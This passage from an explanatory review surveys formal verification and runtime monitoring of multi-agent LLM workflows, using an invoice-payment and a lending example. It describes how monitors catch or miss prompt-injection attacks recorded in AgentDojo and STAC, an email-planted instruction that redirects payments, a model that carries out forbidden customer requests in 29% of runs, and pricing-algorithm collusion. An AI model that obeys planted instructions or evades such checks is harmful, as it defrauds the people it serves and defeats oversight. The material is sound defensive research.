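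Xia and colleagues then had cheaper models carry out all 48 tasks under four arrangements, in 3,456 simulated runs. In the first, agents received the verified steps as instructions, and a monitor rejected any message or lock request that was not on the protocol's list. In the second, a central program handled all messages and locks for the agents. In the third, agents had the instructions and the same tools, but nothing compared their requests with the list. In the fourth, they had only a shared chat room. The results with GPT-5 mini were:

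| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended with agents stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Central program | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Agents that keep acting without making progress also count as "stuck". The central program prevented the most deadlocks but finished far fewer tasks, because it couldn't adapt when one of the agents' other tools failed. The chat room is a weak baseline because its agents had no locks.

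This comparison shows the value of the monitor more than the value of model checking, because even the agents given only instructions were following a verified protocol. Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of model checking in a smaller experiment on 15 tasks, running the same monitored arrangement with protocols that had passed the checker and with versions that had failed. Agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with the verified protocols and 31.1% of runs with the versions that had failed.

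The agents got stuck even though their protocol was proven deadlock-free, because the proof covers only the protocol and a language model doesn't always follow its instructions. The monitor rejects messages that are not on the list but doesn't enforce the order of the steps, so an agent can send a permitted message at the wrong time. Xia and colleagues suggest also tracking each agent's place in the protocol, but they did not test this.

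Some proofs also cover a simpler protocol than the task may have needed. Five of the 29 repairs shortened checks that ran too long, either by lowering the limit on unread messages or by simplifying how the model treated retries. Xia and colleagues report that every final check took under a minute, but when they re-ran five of the hardest tasks, one had not finished after five minutes.

For the invoice company, a TraceFix proof would show that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents can't deadlock, and that they leave no locks held or messages unread at the end. The standard properties don't include "No payment without a valid approval", so the company would have to add it. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that an invoice is genuine, just as the lender's proof couldn't rule out a forged payslip. The model treats the approving agent's judgement as a free choice between approving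 and rejecting, and the checker tries both.

### A monitor for the same rule

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, treats monitoring as a complement to proof for systems that contain a language model, since proving things about the whole system is impractical. A monitor for the invoice rule needs very little memory. For each invoice it stores one value, *valid*, and updates it at each step *n*:

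*valid*(*n*) = approve(*n*) ∨ ( *valid*(*n* − 1) ∧ ¬withdraw(*n*) )

An approval makes the value true, a withdrawal makes it false, and any other event leaves it alone. When the paying agent tries to pay, the monitor reads the value. Here is a trace with two invoices:

| Step | Event | Invoice 17 valid? | Invoice 18 valid? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve 17 | Yes | No | – |
| 2 | Approve 18 | Yes | Yes | – |
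| 3 | Check 17 | Yes | Yes | – |
| 4 | Withdraw 17 | No | Yes | – |
| 5 | Pay 18 | No | Yes | Allows |
| 6 | Pay 17 | No | Yes | Blocks |

The violation depends on steps 1, 4 and 6 together, so a check of step 6 alone would show an ordinary payment to an ordinary supplier.

The table assumes that the monitor receives events from both agents in the right order. If the agents run on different computers, the withdrawal of an approval might still be in transit when the paying agent acts. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) deals with this by defining rules over the history visible to one agent, which consists of its own steps and what it has learned about the others from messages. The paper proves its monitor correct, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. But a withdrawal that hasn't reached the paying agent isn't in its visible history,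 so even a correct monitor of this type would allow the payment. To prevent that, the company still needs a lock or a single shared record of approvals.

### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor can check only the events so far, so it can't settle every kind of rule. "No payment without a valid approval" is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a definite point and later events can't undo it. If the paying agent pays invoice 17 without a valid approval, the rule is broken however the trace continues.

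The company might also want every approved invoice to be paid eventually:

G ( approve(*i*) → F pay(*i*) )

While the agents keep running, no finite trace can violate the rule that an approved invoice must eventually be paid, because the payment might still come. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles such cases by distinguishing permanent violations from pending obligations. An approved but unpaid invoice is pending, and becomes a violation only if the session ends without payment. A deadline is often more useful, because a rule such as "paid within 30 days of approval" can be violated at a definite moment, provided the trace has timestamps.

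There is also a practical difference. A monitor can enforce the payment rule by refusing a payment, but it can't make a language model pay a bill. Fortunately, many of the rules that companies want seem to be of the enforceable kind. *Agentproof* (2026) tested 15 practical policies for agents, and all of them were safety properties. (That is a small set, and the paper's tool was designed for such policies.)

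Some rules involve numbers as well as the order of events. *SoK* points out that plain past-time temporal logic can't express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because it can't add. Rules about approval rates among loan applicants raise the same difficulty. Other monitoring languages include arithmetic, but no monitoring language can be used to determine whether an invoice is genuine if the trace contains no relevant evidence.

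### Checking a call before it runs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each action while the language model is still writing it. A language model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured request such as "pay invoice 17". Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the specification. If it could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it records an error and makes no call.

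Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the specification, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks with another language model playing the customer. The tests covered 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, each with a written policy. One rule is that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order.

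| Model and setting | Runs that followed the policy, without → with Agent-C | Runs that also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
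| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

In another 17 shop tasks, the simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

Agent-C refuses any call that breaks its specification, so the 100% scores are expected from the theorem. They are good evidence that the software works as designed, but weaker evidence that the specification captures what the shop or airline wants. The right-hand column is more informative because it shows that Agent-C helped these models finish their work, although so strict a system might have been expected to stop them. But Qwen3-32B did better on the airline tasks with a simpler rule-based system called AgentSpec, completing 38.7% in line with the policy, compared with 35.8% with Agent-C. All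 these models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less correction.

Agent-C was also designed for one agent. Its specifications can refer to stored data, such as an approval's current status, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. In the invoice workflow, the approving agent changes the data whenever it withdraws an approval. Agent-C could find the approval valid, the approving agent could then withdraw it, and the payment would still go through, which is the same sequence the model checker found. The theorem would not cover this case because its assumption would be false. A lock that covers both Agent-C's check and the payment would make the assumption true, so the company has good reason to verify the protocol even if it also monitors every call.

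### Violations that build up over several steps

Many systems for controlling agents check one call at a time, for example by blocking transfers above a certain amount. These checks can't detect a violation that consists of several permitted calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a military agent that arranges medical evacuations. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permitted, but together they misuse the medical emblem.

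The same problem arises with an agent that reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, it pays a supplier that the company has paid before. In another, it follows an instruction that an attacker planted in an email and sends the money to the attacker's account. Both runs contain the same three kinds of call, so a monitor can tell them apart only by comparing the payee with what the agent found earlier.

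Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well a monitor with this kind of memory does on recorded attacks in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed recordings from two public collections through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agents. AgentDojo contains runs in which text was planted to hijack an agent, and STAC contains 483 chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices.

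On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). The first alarm came before the final harmful call in 1,012 of the flagged attacks. In the other 342 it came at that call, which is early enough only if the monitor can block the call. On STAC, the rules flagged 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). The 136 chains they missed all ended in actions outside the five types, such as calendar changes.

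The monitor also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 normal runs (29.3%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Results varied greatly between settings. In banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of normal runs. In travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of normal runs.

Kekatos and colleagues trace most of the false alarms to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. A rule against risky actions without approval therefore flagged every risky action, which a list of keywords could have done just as well. Recordings can capture approvals, since in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

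A more specific rule reduced false alarms on the banking tasks. Used alone, the rule about moving money flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 11 of 25 normal runs. When restricted to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data, it flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 6 of the 25 normal runs. False alarms also fell across recordings from many other models.

Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. The software was evidently applying the rules correctly, so the missed attacks were due to the rules and the recordings. The invoice company has an advantage over AgentDojo because its approvals are actions by one of its own agents and will appear in the trace if the company logs them. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the agent, the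 recipient, an approval number, and the state before and after.

### Who writes the specification

A company's rules usually start as ordinary prose and have to be translated into temporal logic, which few managers can write. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy. A small model using the resulting specification scored the same as it did with the researchers' own, with 100% compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed.

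*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reaches a much less encouraging conclusion. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The two results don't directly conflict, since they concern different formal languages and the shop's policy was a single, fairly explicit document. The benchmark result is still a reason for caution, because a translation can be a valid formula and have the wrong meaning.

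The two invoice formulas show how easily this could go unnoticed. The formulas with O and S differ only on traces with a withdrawal, so a company that tested its monitor during a week without one would find no difference. Even the better formula lets the paying agent pay the same invoice twice, or pay $5,000 on an approval for $500. The person responsible for payments would probably notice these gaps if someone showed them example traces that the formula allows. That seems a more realistic form of review than asking them to read the logic.

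### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor can enforce a rule only on the actions that pass through it. TraceFix's monitor covers messages and locks and leaves agents free to use their other tools, so it would check the paying agent's request for a lock but not the payment itself. Agent-C and the system built by Xiao and colleagues check tool calls. Monitoring these calls is sensible because an agent affects the outside world only through its tools, but these checks miss anything that people or other programs do. If a clerk can also pay invoices through the bank's website, the company could pay a withdrawn invoice without its monitor reporting a violation.

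The company can close this gap by giving the bank credentials only to a payment service that runs the monitor. Then neither the two agents nor the clerk can pay without the check. The company also has to make sure that the monitor identifies each action correctly. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by looking for keywords in their names. For 47 of 54 tools, this gave exactly the type that they had assigned manually. A company with a dozen tools could sort them all manually, but would have to repeat the work whenever it added a tool.

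### What monitoring costs

The time and memory a monitor needs depend on how it works. Agent-C took an average of 480 seconds per task on ordinary requests, 44% more than the 333 seconds the same model took without it. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, took 494 seconds and needed more memory. Monitors that only update stored values are far faster. In simulations, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues measured processing times of microseconds per event. Xiao and colleagues also report delays orders of magnitude shorter than the alternatives they tested, though two of the three researchers work for a company, Sponsio Labs.

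The records need not take up much space either. Agents in the monitored TraceFix runs made about 62 tool calls per task. If each call produced a one-kilobyte record, 10,000 such tasks a day would produce about 620 megabytes of logs daily, which would fit easily on an ordinary laptop. Keeping all the text that the models read would take more space.

Blocking actions can also leave the company's work unfinished. Dantas and colleagues describe one study, also on τ-bench, in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agent-C's results on τ-bench suggest the opposite, perhaps because it makes the model retry until it finds a permitted call. Both results are tentative. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review their lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two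 studies.

Human review is likely to be the largest expense. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 daily tasks involve a successful attack, and its monitor performs as the five general rules did on AgentDojo. It would flag about 7 of the attacks, along with more than 2,900 normal tasks. Roughly one alarm in 420 would be real, and at five minutes per alarm, the company would need about 30 full-time reviewers. Even if better rules and logs cut the false alarm rate to 1%, reviewers would still face about 100 false alarms and 7 real ones a day.

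## Credit decisions in which every agent passes its check

The lender's rule about approval rates is harder to enforce than the invoice company's rule about payments, because no single refusal breaks it. The lender might instead check that each agent treats applicants consistently, but de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) showed in a short proof in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that this doesn't guarantee fair approval rates. The three work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they write in a personal capacity and don't claim that the bank uses the systems they describe.

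### The proof

In the proof, individual principles constrain what one agent does with the information it has, while collective principles constrain group-level outcomes such as the gap in approval rates. Each agent *i* has a pass rate κᵢ, the share of its decisions that satisfy its local check. According to the proposition, a group can violate a collective principle even when κᵢ = 1 for every agent.

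One example is enough to prove this. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues imagine two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has "thin files", meaning few past loans or cards for a lender to go on, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious agent subtracts points for uncertainty:

adjusted score = *μ* − *λs* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the agent's estimate, *s* is the uncertainty for the applicant's group, *λ* is the agent's degree of caution and *ε* is random error. The agent approves anyone whose adjusted score reaches a threshold. Its local check, which it always passes, is that two applicants with the same adjusted score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision.

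Now add some numbers. Suppose the estimates for both groups follow a bell curve with a mean of 620 and a standard deviation of 40, and the threshold is 600. The agent deducts 10 points from applicants with long credit records and 30 from those with thin files. (Random error is set to zero.)

| | Long records | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 620 | 620 |
| Deduction | 10 | 30 |
| Mean adjusted score | 610 | 590 |
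| Estimate needed for approval | 610 | 630 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |

Two applicants have the same estimate of 620. The one with the long record has an adjusted score of 610 and gets the loan, while the one with the thin file has an adjusted score of 590 and doesn't. The local check never compares them, because their adjusted scores differ.

This example works with a single agent, so it shows what a check on procedure can miss, not how agents affect one another. The lender could find the gap by comparing one agent's approval rates for the two groups, which is also a local check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe their result as deliberately modest, and list interaction between agents as one of several reasons local checks can fail to guarantee that the whole system behaves acceptably.

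### Three steps that each pass

A case that needs several agents is easy to construct. Suppose a lender grants a loan only if an identity agent, an income agent and a credit-history agent all pass the applicant. Each agent passes 90% of applicants with long records and 81% of those with thin files, a ratio of 0.9. The lender checks each agent separately and requires a ratio of at least 0.8, a rule of thumb that US regulators use for hiring, so all three agents pass.

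If passing one step doesn't affect an applicant's chances at the others, the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the process doesn't meet the limit that each step met.

The assumption of independence matters if the lender tests each agent separately on the same pool of applicants. The overall ratio then depends on how much the agents' rejections overlap:

| Overlap between the agents' rejections | Long records, approved | Thin files, approved | Ratio |
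|---|---|---|---|
| All three reject the same people | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Independent | 73% | 53% | 0.73 |
| Nobody is rejected by more than one agent | 70% | 43% | 0.61 |

The separate tests give identical results in all three rows, so the lender has to run the agents together to find the overall ratio.

The lender could also measure each agent only on the applicants who reach it. The three ratios then always multiply to give the overall ratio, however the rejections overlap. A lender that wants at least 0.8 overall could require 0.93 from each agent, since 0.93³ is about 0.80. So local checks can guarantee this group-level outcome if the lender works out each agent's minimum from the overall target. The lender would have to raise that minimum whenever it added an agent, because four agents at 0.93 give only about 0.75.

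### What lending law looks at

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, forbid lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. The lender can defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need that it could not meet in a less harmful way. As de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out, the doctrine examines the institution's pattern of lending, so records showing that each component passed its tests would be a weak defense.

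A thin credit file is not itself a protected characteristic, but the gap between 60% and 40% would raise a question under this doctrine if thin-file applicants came disproportionately from a protected group, as they might if many were recent immigrants.

The doctrine has been losing federal support. An executive order of April 2025 told US agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. A lender's exposure therefore depends on when and where it lends, and on whether it faces a federal agency, a state or a private claimant. (The EU AI Act takes another route and classes credit scoring as high-risk.)

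Regulation B also entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the decision, and telling her that her score was too low isn't enough. This duty applies to each refusal, so a lender that has fixed its approval rates still needs to know why its agents turned a particular person down.

### Comparing the whole group with expectations

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a monitor for the population of agents as a whole. It sorts a sample of recent decisions into categories and compares the shares with those the lender expected. Their statistic, *M*₂, is:

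*M*₂ = 1 − *D*(observed, expected) / ln 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, average the two distributions category by category to get *m*. Then, with *p* for the observed shares and *q* for the expected ones:

*D* = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

*M*₂ is 1 when observed and expected behaviour are identical and 0 when they have no category in common.

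Suppose the lender has equal numbers of applicants from both groups and expects to approve half of each. It actually approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other:

| Category | Expected | Observed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record, approved | 25% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Long record, refused | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Thin file, approved | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Thin file, refused | 25% | 30% | 27.5% |

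The divergence is 0.0051. Dividing by ln 2, which is 0.693, gives 0.0073, so *M*₂ is 0.993.

A 20-point gap in approval rates has lowered *M*₂ by less than 1%, so detecting it would require an alarm threshold very close to 1 and a fairly large sample. With 400 decisions, chance alone would push *M*₂ below 0.9965 about one time in 20, so a fall to 0.993 would stand out, but with 75, chance alone would produce a fall of that size on average. A lender deciding 50 applications a day would need eight days to collect 400, and would keep refusing people in the meantime.

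The choice of categories matters even more. If the monitor recorded only approvals and refusals, there would be half of each, as expected, and *M*₂ would be 1. To include the group in the categories, the lender has to know each applicant's group. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about race or sex on loans other than mortgages, so they often have to guess these characteristics from names and addresses.

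The lender also has to choose the expected distribution. If it uses last year's decisions, and last year's agents also approved 60% and 40%, the monitor will report perfect agreement. *M*₂ detects change from a reference but doesn't measure whether the reference was fair. The lender could try to set a fair reference from each group's repayment record, but it sees repayment only from people it lent to, so it has no evidence that the thin-file applicants it wrongly refused would have repaid.

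It would be simpler to monitor the gap in approval rates directly, since comparing a 20-point gap with a two-point limit requires no logarithms. But *M*₂ might detect changes for which nobody wrote a rule, such as agents suddenly sending far more cases to human staff. It is not yet known whether it does this better than older statistics for detecting drift, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues plan to test this.

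They also specify what should follow an alarm. The lender would first watch the agents more closely, then reduce what they may do without permission, then isolate them from live systems, and finally shut them down. The five levels of authority range from agents whose every output a human must review to agents whose work people review only afterwards. As with the invoice monitor, this works only if all important actions pass through the control point. The alarm also has to come early enough to prevent harm.

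### Two simulations

The first simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues has 200 components that assess applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. Estimates for the group with little credit history are about twice as noisy as those for the other group. Over 400 steps, the components become more cautious about uncertain estimates in response to a shared signal about loan losses. The researchers chose five percentage points as the largest acceptable gap between the two groups' approval rates.

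With local checks alone, the gap grew from 5 points to 41, though no component failed its check. In a second version, whenever the gap exceeded the limit, monitoring software downgraded the top tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap to an average of 5.2 points over 20 runs.

The components are short formulas and contain no language models. Their growing caution is built into the listed settings, where each update to a component's caution is a random draw that averages slightly above zero. All 200 components follow the same rule, so one component alone should develop much the same gap. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a check on procedure can miss a very large disparity, but weak evidence about what happens when agents interact. The version with containment is idealised, since its software measures the true gap immediately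 and no applicants are mislabelled. The simulation also doesn't estimate what the correction would cost the lender.

The second simulation tests whether *M*₂ gives earlier warning than a monitor that counts prohibited actions. Agents choose among eight types of action, one of them prohibited. Nothing changes in half of the 200 runs. In the other half, the mix of permitted actions shifts for 70 steps before the prohibited action becomes more common. Both monitors receive 400 decisions per step, and their thresholds allow false alarms in at most 5% of the unchanged runs.

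*M*₂ raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the prohibited action reached 10% of decisions, compared with 12 steps for the simple count. Both monitors eventually detected every case.

The researchers say they constructed this pattern of drift for the purpose. The simple count had nothing to find during the 70 steps of harmless change, so the length they chose for that phase largely determines the size of the lead. If agents started taking prohibited actions without any earlier shift, the lead could disappear. The unchanged runs also contain no harmless shifts, which are common in real lending (a new advertising campaign would cause one). *M*₂ would raise an alarm at those too, and the 5% figure doesn't include those alarms.

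Nobody has tried the design on real agents in a bank. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set out a five-stage programme of field tests and name the results that should lead a bank to narrow or abandon the design. They acknowledge that a bank testing its own system of control has a reason to find that it works, so they suggest involving outside academics with the right to publish whatever they find.

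### Tracing one refusal through several logs

Suppose the refused applicant earns $3,100 a month, and the lender tells her that her income is too low. The approving agent logged an income of $2,400. The income agent first logged $2,400 from the documents it had received, then $3,100 after requesting a missing payslip.

If each agent keeps its own log, with its own clock and numbering, an auditor may be unable to tell what went wrong, even if every entry is accurate. The approving agent may have decided before the second figure arrived, received the figure and ignored it, or never received it because the message was lost.

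Delegation can also break the chain if the log records which agent acted but not which agent assigned the task. Nian and colleagues add that current traces seldom mark retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate stages. Without those marks, an auditor can't tell whether a decision passed on the first attempt or only on an agent's second, after a check had blocked the first.

The lender can prevent much of this by giving every application and message an identifier and having each agent record the identifiers of the inputs it used. The approving agent's entry would then include the identifier of the first income result, and the auditor would know that the agent had not used the second.

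### Finding the decisive mistake

Even with a complete trace, the auditor must decide which of several mistakes mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could make this judgement. They define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have made a failed run succeed. If a run contains several, they pick the earliest.

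Researchers collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer practical questions, many of which required web searches. For each of 184 failures, three experts identified the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

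The researchers then had language models search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the logs of Magentic-One, a carefully built system with five agents, the best accuracy for naming the step was only 8.8%.

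These scores are a baseline from early 2025. The failed runs came from systems of that period or earlier, and the strongest judges included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have overtaken. An automated judge in 2026 may do much better. The experts' doubts are likely to persist, though, because they are about which mistake to blame, and a more capable model would face the same ambiguity.

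A loan application may also be easier to trace than a web search because it has fewer steps, in a known order. The lender can test a suspected cause by putting the correct income of $3,100 into the stored application, running the approving agent again and seeing whether the decision changes. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the lender should repeat the test, perhaps 50 times with each figure. If the agent approves in 48 of the 50 runs with the correct figure and in 2 of 50 with the wrong one, the wrong figure almost certainly caused the refusal. To run this test, the lender needs to have stored the inputs, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

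Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convention, and it tends to shift blame away from agents late in the chain. If the approving agent also had bank statements showing deposits of $3,100 a month and missed the contradiction, the income agent would still be responsible under the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, because its mistake came first. The lender might reasonably decide that the approving agent needs fixing more urgently, since its job is to catch such contradictions.

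### Refusals for which no agent is responsible

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, instead base responsibility on what each agent could have prevented. They consider agents that act once each in a fixed order, knowing what earlier agents did. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have guaranteed a better one, whatever the later agents chose. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible. If two or more agents are responsible, the mechanism has "diffusion", and each can blame the others.

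Their example of a gap is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner, and the board decides first. If the board says no, the governor can't overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. By this definition, neither is responsible for the execution.

A loan that needs two agents' acceptance has the same structure. Suppose the applicant is creditworthy, so that refusing her is the bad outcome:

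| Identity agent (acts first) | Income agent | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | Refused | Nobody |
| Rejects | Accepts | Refused | Nobody |
| Accepts | Rejects | Refused | Income agent |
| Accepts | Accepts | Granted | – |

In the second row, the identity agent's rejection is the only reason the applicant didn't get her loan. Zhang and colleagues would call the rejection a decisive error. Yet it leaves a responsibility gap, because the identity agent could not have guaranteed a loan by itself. A mechanism can therefore have gaps in this sense even when an auditor can trace every refusal to one agent.

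Mistaken approvals in the same workflow have the opposite problem, diffusion of responsibility. If the lender grants a loan to a fraudster, both agents accepted him and either could have stopped the loan, so both are responsible.

Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is for a computer to find out whether a mechanism has gaps. Let *γ* be a formula that is true when the outcome is acceptable, and let *vᵢ* be the action of agent *i*. Agent *i* could have guaranteed an acceptable outcome if:

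*cᵢ* = ∃*vᵢ* ∀*vᵢ*₊₁ … ∀*vₙ* *γ*

In words, there is an action for agent *i* such that, for all actions of the later agents, *γ* is true. The mechanism is free of gaps if:

∀*v*₁ … ∀*vₙ* ( ¬*γ* → *c*₁ ∨ … ∨ *cₙ* )

A mechanism has no gaps if, whatever the agents do, whenever the outcome is bad, at least one of them could have guaranteed a better one. This condition has the pattern "for all, there is, for all", and problems with this pattern form a class called Π₃. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Computer scientists widely believe that no program can solve all such problems quickly. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, which is one layer easier, and surprisingly, so is checking that a mechanism has neither fault.

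De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite this result as a reason why verification can't replace monitoring and control in banks. Their conclusion is sensible, but the result gives it little support. The result concerns the worst case, in which a compact formula describes an enormous number of possible combinations. Jiang and Naumov note, citing earlier work by Shi, that if every combination is written out as a tree, a program can check for gaps in time that grows moderately with the size of the tree. Twenty agents that each accept or reject have about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer could easily check. Larger workflows run into the same state explosion as model checking, which is still useful for workflows of moderate size.

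A more serious limitation is that the model's agents act only once and know everything that happened before. Language-model agents retry, send work back and sometimes miss messages, so a proof that the planned workflow has no gaps might not apply to the actual one.

Preventing a gap through design is often easier than searching for one. Changing the order of the agents sometimes removes a gap, but not when either agent can reject, because only the names in the table would change. The lender could instead add a reviewer who acts last and can overturn any approval or refusal. The workflow would then have neither gaps nor diffusion, because the reviewer could have prevented every wrongful refusal and every wrongful loan, while no earlier agent could have guaranteed any outcome.

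How well this solution works depends on the reviewer's working conditions. The definition covers what reviewers have the power to do, but not whether they have time to read what they approve.

### A claimed limit on accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that above a certain level of autonomy no assignment of responsibility to individuals can be legitimate. They set four conditions for a legitimate assignment. Only those who contributed to an outcome may carry responsibility for it, nobody's share may exceed their probability of foreseeing it, at least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to 100%.

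Their measure of an agent's autonomy is the proportion of its actions outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the proportion of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. In a feedback loop of *k* humans and agents, they claim that nobody can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*, where *Λ* is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. The shares then add up to at most *k*(1 − *Λ*), which is less than 1 whenever:

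*Λ* > 1 − 1/*k*

With three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.81, each could carry at most 19% of the responsibility, and 43% would be left over.

The theorem doesn't cover a workflow that runs in one direction, such as the loan chain, because it requires a loop in which people and AI systems respond to each other. The claimed limit on foresight is also flawed. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, everyone can foresee it with a probability of about 95%, however independent the agents are, but at an autonomy of 0.81 the limit would be 19%. In the appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a version that adds the outcome's ordinary frequency, but the main theorem leaves this term out, and its conclusion doesn't follow for common outcomes.

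The foresight condition has a problem with rare outcomes that has nothing to do with AI or autonomy. If a driver speeds through a village with a 1% chance of killing someone, and does kill someone, the condition allows the driver at most 1% of the responsibility, which few people would accept. The shares of responsibility also need not add up to 100%. Under joint and several liability, which the paper mentions, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm.

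Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but the test could not have produced any because the program calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula. They fairly describe the exercise as a check of internal consistency. The paper doesn't establish a limit that a lender or regulator should plan around.

### Who answers to the applicant

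Applicants can still have someone to hold to account when there are gaps between agents. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If one lender runs all the agents, it answers for a wrongful refusal whichever agent caused it. Tracing the cause then mainly helps the lender give the correct reason and repair the right component. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would go further, assigning a named human role to each control and having internal auditors examine only controls they don't operate.

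Tracing the cause matters more to the applicant when the agents belong to different companies. If an outside firm runs the identity check and a credit bureau supplies the score, each company can blame the others, and the lender can't read their logs without permission. A contract can require all three to use the same identifiers and keep their records. Competing firms whose agents affect one another through market prices usually have no such contract.

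## Detecting collusion between pricing algorithms

Two shops, A and B, sell the same phone charger. Each pays $2 for it and has a program that picks a price of $3, $4 or $5 every morning. The shops belong to different companies and their programs exchange no messages, but each program can read the other shop's price. Shop A's daily profit depends on both prices:

| | B charges $3 | B charges $4 | B charges $5 |
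|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges $3** | $65 | $90 | $110 |
| **A charges $4** | $70 | $110 | $170 |
| **A charges $5** | $30 | $60 | $150 |

B's profits mirror A's. Each shop earns most on any given day by charging $4, whatever the other charges. Competition should therefore lead both to charge $4 and earn $110 each. If both charge $5, each earns $150 and customers pay a dollar more. Economists call a price above the competitive level, such as this $5, supracompetitive.

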